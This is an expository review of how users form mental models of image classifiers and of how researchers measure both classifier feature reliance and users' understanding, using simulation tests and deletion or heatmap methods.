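# Interactive Exploration and Users' Mental Models of Image Classifiers

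## What users believe about a classifier and what it does

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "wolf" or "husky". Engineers give a learning algorithm many labelled pictures, and the algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. The finished program can be very accurate even when its builders don't know which parts of a picture it depends on. Users still form beliefs about what it depends on, and those beliefs can be wrong.

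Researchers in explainable AI try to correct users' mistaken beliefs about a classifier, usually by giving them a finished display of what mattered in a picture. Another approach is to let people change the picture themselves, for example by erasing the background or recolouring a wing, and see how the classifier's answer changes. This seems an obvious way to learn how the classifier works, but it may not bring people's beliefs closer to the truth, and even defining "closer" takes some care.

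### A classifier that relied on snow

The standard example of a wrong belief about a classifier comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier. They used only 20 photographs, picked by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom of the photo, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

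They then showed ten photos with the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students, who had all taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. The classifier got eight right, but labeled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photos with explanations marking the regions that had counted most towards each answer, and answered the same questions again.

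Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 participants trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

That is a large shift, but the experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Every student saw the explanations, so there was no comparison group that just looked at the ten photos a second time. Nearly half had already mentioned snow before the explanations, although all of those students were guessing at other patterns too. The scoring was also generous, because students got credit for naming snow, background or something equivalent as a feature the classifier *may* be using, even if they didn't believe that it ignored the animal entirely. Still, before the explanations, more than a third of a trained audience was ready to trust a classifier that ignored the animal, despite having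 seen both of its telltale mistakes.

Snow is a spurious feature here because it occurs with a class in the training data but isn't part of what defines that class. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is in the data, from a shortcut, which exists only once a model relies on that correlation. Some of these correlations come from the world (waterbirds spend more time near water) and others from how someone collected the pictures, as when only the waterbird photos carry a photographer's signature. Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the task. If the task were to classify habitats, the relevant feature would be the water rather than the bird.

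The husky classifier was a toy example even in 2016, but newer models have the same problem. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) describes spurious correlations as widespread in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text and is often used as a classifier. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about pictures and found that even the state-of-the-art ones frequently relied on spurious correlations.

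### Scores, displays and changes

For each class, an image classifier first computes a logit, a raw value that can be any number. The softmax formula then turns the logits into confidence scores, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. It raises *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results for all classes. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the scores are about 0.88 and 0.12. When Ribeiro and colleagues gave Google's Inception network a picture containing an acoustic guitar, it returned scores of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". Someone who saw only the top label would miss how close the other scores were. They might also miss that a class's score can rise when another class's logit falls, even if its own logit stays the same.

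A heatmap is the usual way to explain a classifier's score to a user. It is a coloured overlay that marks the image regions a method rates as important to the output. Heatmaps are normally static explanations, which the user can look at but not change. In interactive exploration, the user repeatedly changes the classifier's input, or the parts it attends to, and observes the new output.

An interactive control allows exploration in this sense only if it lets users find out something about the classifier that the display hasn't already shown. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) gave people explanations of a bird classifier with several kinds of controls. One control hid the less important regions and another named the part of the bird under the cursor, but both changed only the display. A further control let people swap the colour of a wing and see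 whether the predicted species changed, so it is the only one of the three that allows exploration.

### Mental models

The idea that users form mental models of machines predates modern image classifiers. In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, Norman (1983) watched people do arithmetic on pocket calculators and asked them to think aloud. They pressed the clear button several times before each problem on every calculator, though only one type needed clearing. One reason they gave was that a press sometimes doesn't register. Norman thought this habit was a sensible simplification because people could follow one rule for every calculator instead of remembering which type needed clearing.

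Norman describes a mental model as a person's beliefs about a system. People form these models by using the system, and they use them to understand and predict what it will do. A mental model doesn't have to be technically accurate, and usually isn't, but it has to work. Norman also found that mental models are incomplete and unstable. People forget details, confuse similar devices, and have trouble "running" the model in their heads to see what follows from it.

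In Norman's notation, *t* is a system and *C(t)* is a correct, complete description of it, worked out by a teacher or scientist. *M(t)* is the user's mental model of the system, and *C(M(t))* is the researcher's picture of that mental model, which the researcher can get only by observation and experiment. For an image classifier, the closest thing to *C(t)* is the reference importance, a measurement of how much each feature affects the output. *C(M(t))* is the beliefs that users express in a questionnaire or test. A study that compares users with a classifier therefore compares two sets of measurements, either of which can be inaccurate, and never compares *M(t)* with *t* directly.

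The calculator users had a wrong belief about the clear button but still got their sums right, and the same thing happens with algorithms. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, define understanding as a match between the AI's input-output mapping and the user's mental model of that mapping. Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, similarly want a mental model that mirrors the system's overall behaviour. If the match held for every possible picture, the user's beliefs about features would have to be right as well, but no test can include them all. Someone who believed that the classifier recognised the animal would have correctly predicted eight of its answers on the ten husky and wolf photos.

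The best numbers on how often people predict well from wrong beliefs come from social media feeds, not images. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) had 1,250 people study a feed of political posts, practise with feedback, and then predict which of two new posts the hidden algorithm would rank higher. There were 25 algorithms, and each person saw one. Participants whose description of the algorithm fully matched it predicted 97.5% of the pairs correctly, while those whose description was completely wrong predicted 55%, barely better than guessing. However, 8% of all participants predicted at least 80% of pairs correctly with a description that matched the algorithm poorly or not at all. Two people with almost perfect scores thought the algorithm pushed down posts that were 15 to 17 days old, when it was counting first-person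 pronouns. Like wolves and snow, the two features must have occurred together in that set of posts.

Users' feeling that they understand a classifier is also a poor guide to whether they do. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), some participants got fully correct explanations of an AI system, and others got explanations that were only 70% or 55% correct. With the correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI works, compared with 40% and 37% with the degraded ones. This drop was more gradual than the drop in people's ability to predict the AI's output. Across the experiment, self-ratings correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with prediction accuracy (0.24 at most). *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding explanations written by a language model to visualizations raised perceived understanding and perceived trust among 128 people. Those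 gains may be worthwhile, but they don't show whether anyone's beliefs became more correct.

### One picture or all of them

A user's beliefs about a classifier should match its decision logic, which is how its output depends on features of the picture, alone and in combination. The combinations matter because a feature can look irrelevant when someone removes it by itself. For example, when Ribeiro and colleagues removed single words from product reviews, the output of a decision tree (a classifier made of a chain of yes-or-no tests) often stayed the same, even though the tree was using those words.

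Decision logic can be local or global. Local logic concerns one picture, such as how the confidence score would change if this husky had grass behind it instead of snow. Global logic is the pattern across all the pictures the classifier might be given. Ribeiro and colleagues could state the global logic of their husky classifier in a sentence because they had made it so crude. Even so, a user who learned from one photo that "snow means wolf" would be slightly wrong. A light background at the bottom of the picture was enough for the classifier to predict "wolf", so it might well have labeled a husky on pale sand as a wolf too.

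People easily generalize from one case. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that users may turn local explanations into global beliefs. They seem to have little alternative, since most of the evidence they get is local. This is also true of exploration, where each edit concerns one picture. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed showing users a small set of explanations, chosen to cover as many important features as possible without repetition. This is manageable for text, because a word is the same word in every document. But a patch of one photograph has no fixed counterpart in the next, and they left the image version for future work.

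### Convergence and its lookalikes

Convergence is a lasting reduction in the gap between a user's mental model and the classifier's decision logic over rounds of interaction. Suppose the reference importance of snow is 1 and that of the animal's shape is 0. A user first rates them 0.2 and 0.9, an average distance of 0.85 from the reference. After several rounds of editing, the user rates them 0.9 and 0.3, and the distance falls to 0.2. If it is back at 0.85 a week later, the user has not converged. Norman's remarks about forgetting suggest that this is a real possibility.

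Agreement that was there from the start can also look like convergence. Yang and colleagues showed 89 pictures to people who had no explanation and asked which of two labels a classifier had chosen. They picked the true label in 73% of trials, which fits the idea that people expect an AI to label pictures roughly as they would. If a classifier is nearly always right, this expectation alone would produce excellent predictions, and a researcher who tested people only after they had explored would attribute those predictions to the exploration. Yang and colleagues had deliberately included 59 pictures that the classifier got wrong. On those, heatmaps raised the match between people's predictions and the classifier's answers by about 14 percentage points, while the match fell slightly on the pictures it got right. Learning is clearest where the user's starting assumption fails, so a test needs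 to include such cases and measure users' predictions before the exploration begins.

Trusting a classifier more is also different from understanding it better. In the husky study, trust fell as more participants noticed the role of snow, as one would hope. Davis and colleagues argue that trust is a flawed measure of an explanation because a design that aims for trust can mislead people about what the system can do. They would prefer that researchers test whether people can use what they have learned. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) did this by returning to huskies and wolves and testing whether participants could predict the classifier's answers.

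The gap can also close if somebody changes the classifier to suit its users. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with a classifier that sorted posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. Crowd workers marked words that they thought it should ignore, the researchers retrained it without those words, and after three rounds it did much better on new web pages. The paper describes these users as "converging to similar correct models", but it was the classifier that changed. *Editable XAI* (2026), which works with tables of data on incomes, house prices and heart disease, lets users edit the AI's explanations and aims for alignment in both directions. That may be a better goal for a working system, but a study of whether people learn has to keep the classifier fixed while they explore it.

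In *Interaction as Explanation*, Yun (2024) proposed a tool for painting over parts of an image. Yun wrote that using it aligns people's mental models with the classifier's logic, but ran no user study.

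## Finding out what the classifier relies on

Suppose a user says that a classifier ignores the background. Somebody has to find out whether that's true before marking the answer right or wrong. This was easy for the husky classifier, but for most classifiers nobody knows beforehand what they rely on. A classifier may not use what a sensible person would look at, and it may not pick up a bias planted in its training pictures, so neither is safe to assume.

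Deciding by intuition what the classifier relies on defeats the purpose, because users' intuitions are what the researcher wants to check. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) gives the example of a bird species that appears only in front of trees. The classifier may be using the trees as well as the bird, so the bird's outline, though the obvious reference, may be incomplete. Widely used models also rely on surroundings. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent generate and edit pictures to test what vision models depend on. The tests showed that CLIP recognizes teachers by classroom backgrounds, and that YOLOv8, a program that detects objects in street scenes, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Most people would probably accept "it looks for people" as a correct description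 of a pedestrian detector, though that description leaves out the crosswalks.

### A bias in the data and a bias in the model

Planting a bias in the training data is better than guessing, but it only shows which cues the classifier *could* use. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) made training pictures in which every class had its own colour, shape, size and orientation, so a network could classify them all correctly using any one of these cues. To see which cue it had used, they tested it on mismatched pictures, such as one with the colour of class 3 and the shape of class 2. Three quite different kinds of network all labelled almost every picture by its colour. For two of them, accuracy on the other cues was 33.3%, which is chance level with three classes. A researcher who had planted the shape cue and treated it as the correct answer would have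 marked down every user who correctly said that shape was irrelevant.

A classifier can rely on a feature more than the feature's correlation with the class justifies. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both helped predict the class. The square's colour was the more reliable predictor, but when the circle took up more of the picture, the network relied on the circle's colour more than an optimal classifier would have.

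A network may also use cues that nobody planted, so the only way to know what it relies on after training is to measure it. Scimeca and colleagues repeated their test on photos of faces, where age, gender and ethnicity were all correlated with the class. The networks classified photos that followed this pattern perfectly, but none of the three cues was enough to explain this, so Scimeca and colleagues suspected another, unlabeled cue.

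### Two4Two

The cleanest way to measure what a classifier relies on is to use pictures in which only one thing changes. Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021) built a picture generator, *Two4Two*, for this purpose. They decided against everyday photographs partly because people bring different knowledge to them. In an earlier study, some participants had started reasoning about horse-riding equipment. The existing BAM dataset let researchers vary the background separately by pasting objects onto unrelated scenes, but unusual combinations, such as a dog in a bamboo forest, might confuse people.

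Each Two4Two picture shows one of two abstract animals, Peeky or Stretchy. Both have eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs is moved inwards on Peeky and outwards on Stretchy. The leg position is a number from 0 to 1. Peekies go up to 0.52 and Stretchies start at 0.48, so between those values the two animals are equally likely and can't be told apart by their legs. The software also sets the animal's colour (blue to red), the shape of its blocks (cubes to spheres), the background colour, and the animal's position, rotation and bending.

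Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, planted two different biases in these pictures:

- In the ambiguous range of leg positions, Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies blue. Colour therefore helps exactly where the legs don't. Further from the middle, the colours gradually became random.
- Clear Peekies (leg position up to 0.45) had mostly cubic blocks, and clear Stretchies (0.55 and up) had mostly round ones. In between, shape was random. Shape therefore goes with the class in most pictures, but it never adds anything that the legs don't already show.

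Everything else was independent of the class. An ideal classifier would use the legs and the colour, and would have no need for shape.

### Changing one attribute at a time

The classifier in this study was a neural network that got 96.7% of test pictures right. It returned a single logit, positive for one animal and negative for the other. Sixt and colleagues measured what it relied on in four steps:

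1. Generate a picture from a full set of attribute values.
2. Give one attribute a new value and generate the picture again, with all the other values unchanged.
3. Run the classifier on both pictures and subtract one logit from the other.
4. Repeat this for many pictures and for every attribute.

They then summarized the differences in three ways. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the classifier's answer switched from one animal to the other. The median absolute logit change is the size of a typical difference, ignoring its direction. For R², they fitted a straight line that predicts the logit change from the change in the attribute. If *d* is an observed logit change, *p* the line's prediction and *m* the average change, then

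R² = 1 − (sum of (*d* − *p*)²) / (sum of (*d* − *m*)²).

R² is close to 1 if moving the legs outwards nearly always changes the logit in the same direction and in proportion to the movement. It is close to 0 if the line predicts the logit no better than the average logit does.

| Attribute changed | Flip rate (%) | Median logit change | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.68 | 2.493 | 0.933 |
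| Colour | 7.08 | 0.886 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.92 | 0.577 | 0.307 |
| Bending | 3.64 | 0.605 | 0.000 |
| Rotation (pitch) | 3.50 | 0.627 | 0.000 |
| Rotation (yaw) | 3.48 | 0.669 | 0.001 |
| Horizontal position | 3.38 | 0.581 | 0.000 |
| Vertical position | 2.96 | 0.597 | 0.007 |
| Background | 2.64 | 0.523 | 0.006 |
| Rotation (roll) | 2.26 | 0.413 | 0.001 |

The legs rank first on every measure, and colour ranks second. Even a classifier that used only the legs would flip only about half of its answers, because a randomly chosen new leg position falls on the same side of the middle about half the time. The legs' flip rate may therefore look low for the feature that defines the animals.

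### Is shape relevant?

A user who says that shape is irrelevant may be right or wrong, depending on the measure and the cut-off. The user is right if the cut-off is a flip rate of 5%, but wrong if it is 3.7%. At a cut-off of 3.6%, bending also counts as relevant, although it was unrelated to the class in the training data.

Ranked by median logit change, shape comes eighth out of ten, behind five attributes that were independent of the class, so any cut-off that includes shape also includes all five. A typical change of shape would raise an undecided classifier's confidence score from 0.5 to about 0.64, compared with about 0.63 for background and about 0.92 for legs.

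Only R² clearly separates shape from the other attributes, with 0.307 for shape and 0.007 for the next highest. But requiring an R² of at least 0.5 would exclude shape too.

Sixt and colleagues wrote down the correct answers before they collected any data. They counted legs, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture (rotation or bending) as irrelevant, so users who called shape irrelevant were marked wrong. This scoring is defensible because changing the shape pushed the classifier's output in a fairly consistent direction, while bending the animal mostly shifted it in no consistent direction. However, a user who took "relevant" to mean "can change the answer" could fairly object that bending changed the answer almost as often as shape did.

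R² measures how consistent an effect is, so a tiny but consistent effect can score close to 1. It also misses effects that a straight line can't describe. Yaw runs through a full circle, so its lowest and highest values are the same pose, and a line fits it poorly. The paper takes an R² near 0 to mean that flips go in a random direction, but this doesn't follow for yaw, which had the largest logit change of all the unbiased attributes.

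The same paper contains a fourth way to rank the attributes, which puts shape above colour. The network is invertible, so it can turn its internal description of a picture back into a picture. Sixt and colleagues shifted that description steadily from one animal towards the other and used a second network to measure what changed in the resulting pictures. On a scale from 0 to 1, leg position changed by 0.662, shape by 0.624, colour by 0.440 and background by 0.045. Shape may score so high because the network also learned to produce realistic pictures, and most of the clear Stretchies it was trained on were round. If so, this ranking partly reflects the data rather than the classifier's decisions.

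Disagreements like this are common. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that three established tests of whether an explanation reflects a model can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They break each test down into the inputs it compares, the response it counts as favourable, and the way it combines the results. The flip rate, the logit change and R² all compare the same pairs of pictures but differ in the other two respects. They conclude that researchers have to justify these choices by what the explanation is for. They study the letters US lenders send to rejected applicants, but the advice also applies to pictures. The flip rate suits users who need to know when the label will change, while the size and direction of the change matter more to users who watch a confidence score move as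 they edit.

### Heatmaps as a reference

Few classifiers come with a generator like Two4Two. Heatmaps would be a convenient reference instead, because they already assign a number to every part of the picture. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether those numbers depend on what the classifier has learned. They trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photos. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each did, and the third had no watermarks.

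The classifiers differed in how they used the watermark. Clark and colleagues scored them by AUROC, the chance that a classifier rates a random dog photo as more dog-like than a random cat photo. The score of the classifier trained on unevenly distributed watermarks fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer associated with dogs. The classifier trained on evenly distributed watermarks scored about 0.89 on all the test sets.

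But the heatmaps for the two were almost the same. All five methods gave the watermarked area roughly twice the average importance whenever the watermark was there. The presence of a watermark in the test photo explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether the watermark had been associated with the class in training explained 2% or 3%. A simple edge detector, which doesn't involve the classifier, produced similar maps.

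The heatmaps gave the watermark even more importance for classifiers trained without any watermarks. Some importance was warranted, because the watermark did affect these classifiers' output. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test photos had one. The near-identical heatmaps for uneven and even watermarks are a much more serious problem, and they mean that these five methods can't serve as the ground truth for what a classifier relies on.

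A heatmap that highlights a Two4Two animal's body also can't show whether the animal's colour or shape mattered, because both occupy the same pixels. Better heatmap methods would have the same limitation.

### Deletion tests

Researchers could use only heatmaps that pass a test, such as the deletion test. In this test, they remove parts of the picture from most to least important according to the heatmap, and record the classifier's confidence score after each removal. The faster the score falls, the smaller the area under its curve and the better the heatmap.

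The result of a deletion test depends on what replaces the removed parts of the image. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran deletion tests on a classifier of breast MRI scans. When they painted the removed patches black, the popular heatmap method Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and removing patches in random order scored 0.355, so Grad-CAM seemed barely better than a random order. When they instead blocked the patches inside the network, so that it never processed them, Grad-CAM's score hardly changed, at 0.336, but the random order scored 0.512. The black patches were darker than anything in the test scans, and probably lowered the score wherever they were placed. The classifier was right on only 57% of test scans, so the exact numbers may not hold for more accurate classifiers.

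*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes two earlier attempts to fix deletion tests. ROAR retrains the model on pictures with the deletions so that the holes become familiar to it. ROAD instead fills the holes with estimated values, and its developers also found that the shape of a hole can reveal the class. Retraining has a drawback for a study of users' beliefs, because it measures a new classifier rather than the one the users explored.

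A similar problem arises when researchers suppress a feature across the whole picture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) smoothed away texture, or cut pictures into squares and shuffled them to break up shapes. ResNet50, a widely used network, kept 80% of its accuracy after smoothing. It kept 83% after shuffling with large squares, but only 28% with small ones. They concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape, contradicting a well-known claim that they rely on texture.

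Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, objected that a bigger loss may only mean the picture was more badly damaged. They estimated the damage without using the classifiers, by checking how well simple measurements of colour and pattern still separated the categories. At equal damage, all five of the convolutional networks they tested lost more from blurring than from distorted shapes, which again suggests a reliance on texture. However, they had also replaced the shuffling with a smooth distortion, and in their pilot test, before any matching, four of the five networks already lost more from blurring. Some of the reversal therefore probably comes from the new distortion rather than the matching. The two groups' conflicting results show how much a classifier's apparent preference for shape or texture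 depends on how researchers remove each feature.

### Known locations and built-in reliance

A localisation test compares a heatmap with the place where the researcher put the class information. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, for example, places circles, squares and triangles on busy scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books, and uses the shape's location as the correct answer. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* points out that high accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model uses the intended feature, so these tests have the same problem as planted biases. The classifier may need only one corner of a triangle, and it may also use pixels outside the shape. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that background pixels with no class information can still help a model to filter noise out of the signal. A user who correctly said that the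 background mattered would then be marked wrong when judged against the shape's location.

Researchers can avoid this by building the reliance into the model. *ShapBPT* (2026) includes tests on an artificial model whose output is the share of the object's pixels that are visible. This gives an exact reference, although the model is nothing like a trained network. The 130 test models of Li and colleagues are more realistic. To make a bird detector that depends on beaches, they combined an ordinary object detector with a second program that checks for a beach and lowers the score if there isn't one. This works as long as the second program recognizes beaches reliably. The approach seems a good compromise for user studies because the pictures can be ordinary photographs.

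### Photographs

When an existing classifier is tested on real pictures, there is no list of attribute values from which to regenerate a picture with one value changed. The closest substitute is an image editor, which may change more than the intended attribute. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) reports that commercial editors often alter whatever stands out in a picture instead of the intended attribute. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) found that a single edit to a face photo by an older method changed hair colour, gender and makeup together. If the classifier's answer then flips, there is no way to tell which of the three changes caused it.

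Researchers can at least check the edits. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) marks the region that an edit should affect, and requires enough change inside it and very little outside. This catches a background that shifts when only the bird should have changed, but not an edit that changes both the bird's colour and its shape. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) raises the related concern that when a generator alters a picture to flip a classifier's answer, it can be hard to tell whether the alterations come from the classifier or from what the generator has learned about how such pictures look. A reference for photographs is therefore an estimate, and small differences between features in it shouldn't be used to judge whether a user is right.

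### A checklist for a usable reference

- It should list features that users can name. Nobody has beliefs about pixel 20,417. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, generated artificial birds and removed one body part at a time, which gives an importance for each part that researchers can compare directly with what people say.
- It should cover joint effects as well as single ones. If changing the background moves the logit by 1, changing the animal moves it by 1, and changing both moves it by 5, the extra 3 belongs to the combination, and a table of single changes like the one for Two4Two will miss it. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) includes edits of this kind, with several attributes changed together in pictures of faces, birds and plants.
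- It should state which pictures it covers, and these should match the pictures that users are asked about. Colour's flip rate of 7.08% is an average over all Two4Two animals, but the range in which colour adds information is only 4% of the leg scale. Among those ambiguous animals the rate is probably much higher. Someone who had explored only clear Peekies and Stretchies might reasonably conclude that colour hardly matters.
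- The measure and the cut-off should be in writing before any user answers. For borderline features such as shape in Two4Two, it is fairer to ask how much the feature matters, or to leave it out of the score.

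## Measuring what the user believes about the classifier

A reference importance is useful only if there are users' beliefs to compare it with. To measure them, researchers can ask users to predict the classifier's answers, change a picture so that the answer changes, say which features matter, describe the classifier's rule in their own words, or rate how well they understand it. These measures often give different results for the same person, so a study's conclusion can depend on which ones the researchers picked.

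### Forward simulation

In forward simulation, the user predicts the classifier's output for a new input. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed it as a test of explanations, and specified that users should predict what the model outputs regardless of the correct answer. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, define it formally for tables of data, and the definition works for pictures too. Let *f* be the classifier and *x* a picture, so that *f*(*x*) is the classifier's answer. The user sees *x*, possibly with an explanation, and makes a prediction *u* without seeing *f*(*x*). Over *N* test pictures,

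forward accuracy = (number of pictures for which *u* = *f*(*x*)) / *N*.

The true class doesn't appear in this formula, but it can still distort the score, because users can usually see what is in the picture. Suppose a two-class classifier is right on 90 of 100 pictures. A user who knows nothing about the classifier and names the true class each time will agree with it 90% of the time, while predicting none of its ten errors. A user who has worked out the classifier's rule perfectly will score 100%, only ten points more. If the test instead has 50 pictures that the classifier gets right and 50 that it gets wrong, the first user's score drops to 50% and the second user's stays at 100%.

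Balancing the classifier's right and wrong answers isn't quite enough. If all 50 errors are huskies that the classifier calls wolves, and the 50 correct answers are half wolves and half huskies, the classifier answers "wolf" 75 times. A user who always says "wolf" would score 75%. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided this in their tests with film reviews and income records by using equal numbers of all four combinations of true and predicted class. On such a set, a user scores 50% by always giving the same answer, always naming the true class, or always naming the other class.

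An accurate classifier may not make enough mistakes to fill a balanced test. For one of their experiments, Colin and colleagues had to find two classes that their classifier often confused, and chose kit foxes and red foxes. A balanced test thus contains a larger share of difficult pictures than usual. Researchers can address this by reporting users' accuracy separately for pictures the classifier gets right (*a*) and pictures it gets wrong (*b*). The balanced score is (*a* + *b*)/2, while the score on ordinary pictures for the 90% classifier would be 0.9*a* + 0.1*b*.

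People may also make the same mistakes as the classifier for reasons of their own. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) used language models in place of users to predict text classifiers' answers. On several balanced sets, the language models scored above 70% knowing only the task and the class names. Even if they matched all of the classifier's correct answers, they must have matched at least 40% of its errors to score that high. Some of the texts were probably misleading, just as a blurry photo of a husky could fool both a person and an image classifier. So even a balanced test needs a baseline score from before the user has learned anything about the classifier.

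Most tests are short, so users can also score above chance by luck. Someone who guesses on 20 two-class pictures has a one in four chance of getting at least 12 right, so a score of 60% is weak evidence that an individual has learned anything.

### Testing people before and after

Hase and Bansal measured what explanations add by testing the same people before and after they saw explanations. They recruited 32 students, some of whom took part a second time with different data. In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's answers but no explanations, then predicted its answers for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again.

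Five kinds of explanation had mostly small or uncertain effects. LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used in the husky study, gave the clearest improvement, raising accuracy on the income records by about 11 points, give or take 9, across forward and counterfactual tests. None of the methods clearly helped with the film reviews. With five methods each tested on two types of data, only one of the ten comparisons was significant, and there would be roughly a 40% chance of at least one significant result by luck even if no method worked.

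Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations alone. Colin and colleagues object that everyone saw the examples first without explanations and then with them, so people could have improved through practice. The objection is fair because the students had also studied every example twice by the end. Colin and colleagues instead gave different groups different explanations or none, and divided accuracy with explanations by accuracy without them to get what they call a Utility score.

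A study of exploration can combine the two designs. Everyone takes a test before and after. In between, one group changes pictures while another only looks at them. If the explorers improve from 55% to 75% and the others from 55% to 65%, exploration accounts for 10 points of the explorers' 20-point gain.

### Counterfactual simulation

In the original version of counterfactual simulation, the user sees an input and the model's output, and says what would have to change to get a different output. Bin Rawshan and colleagues let the user change one attribute of *x*, which turns it into *x*′. The user succeeds if the classifier's answer changes:

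counterfactual accuracy = (number of inputs for which *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*)) / *N*.

Hase and Bansal used a variant in which the researchers make the change and the user predicts *f*(*x*′). This is easier to run with many people because participants don't have to come up with an edit.

Counterfactual simulation can distinguish beliefs that lead to the same forward predictions. A user who thinks the classifier recognises the animal and one who thinks it recognises snow will both predict "wolf" for a photo of a wolf in the snow. But they will disagree about what happens when someone replaces the snow with grass.

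Base rates matter here too, because changing the background of a Two4Two picture rarely flipped the classifier's answer. A user who always predicted "no change" would be right about 97% of the time. Even for colour, which the classifier did use, that user would be right 93% of the time. One solution is to choose edits so that half of them change the answer, as Hase and Bansal did. Another is to ask whether the confidence score will go up or down. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 papers with user studies, calls this a marginal effects query.

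Users who make the edits themselves can succeed without knowing much about the classifier. Pasting a husky over the wolf might well change the classifier's answer, but it wouldn't show what the user believed. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (*Explain, Edit, and Understand*, 2021) therefore limited what people could change. Their participants edited hotel reviews to lower a classifier's confidence that a review was fake, or that it was genuine. They had to leave the described experience of the hotel unchanged, and the researchers rejected edits that rewrote too much.

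However, their participants saw the confidence score change as they edited, even during the test. Someone who didn't know how the classifier works could try edits for three minutes and keep whichever ones lowered the score. Counting only the first edit, or hiding the result, would measure beliefs better. Bin Rawshan and colleagues didn't show people how the AI classified their edited cases.

It is also hard to know what counts as a good score. Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested 340 people on data about wines and mushrooms. Among those who learned about the wine classifier from a decision tree, forward accuracy was 74.8% with the tree visible and 63.9% without it, but only 26.8% of their edits changed the AI's answer. The paper attributes the lower counterfactual scores to the difficulty of reasoning backwards from an answer to an input. That is plausible, but the two scores can't be compared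 directly, because a guess is right half the time in the forward test, whereas the success rate of a random edit depends on how many edits would work. Researchers can measure this rate by making random edits, and should report it alongside users' scores.

Despite these problems, editing can reveal partial knowledge that forward simulation misses. In one of Arora and colleagues' experiments, some participants saw during practice how much weight a simple classifier gave to each word. In forward simulation, they did about as well as participants who hadn't seen the weights (54.5% against 53.1%). But their edits lowered the classifier's confidence by 8.9 points on average, compared with 5.9 for the other group. Someone who knows a few words that count towards "fake" can change the score without being able to predict how the classifier will label a whole review.

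### When the test gives away the answer

An explanation that stays visible during a test can leak the classifier's answer. Colin and colleagues describe an explanation that encodes only the classifier's prediction. If a heatmap were red whenever the classifier predicted wolf and blue whenever it predicted husky, people would soon predict its answers perfectly without learning anything about snow. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) contains an even simpler case, in which the explanation is a full stop for positive texts and a comma for negative ones.

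Real explanations leak as well. Hase and Bansal point out that LIME's display for a case includes the predicted probability, which nearly gives away the model's answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) estimates that explanations written by people leak the answer about 85% of the time in one collection of texts and 97% in another, so a leak doesn't make an explanation bad. To correct for leaks, the paper proposes splitting the test cases by whether the explanation alone gives away the answer, calculating how much the explanation improves predictions in each group, and averaging the two results. *Evaluating Explanations* questions whether averaging solves the problem and recommends withholding explanations during the test. Withholding them is simpler and seems clearly better when the aim is to find out what people have learned.

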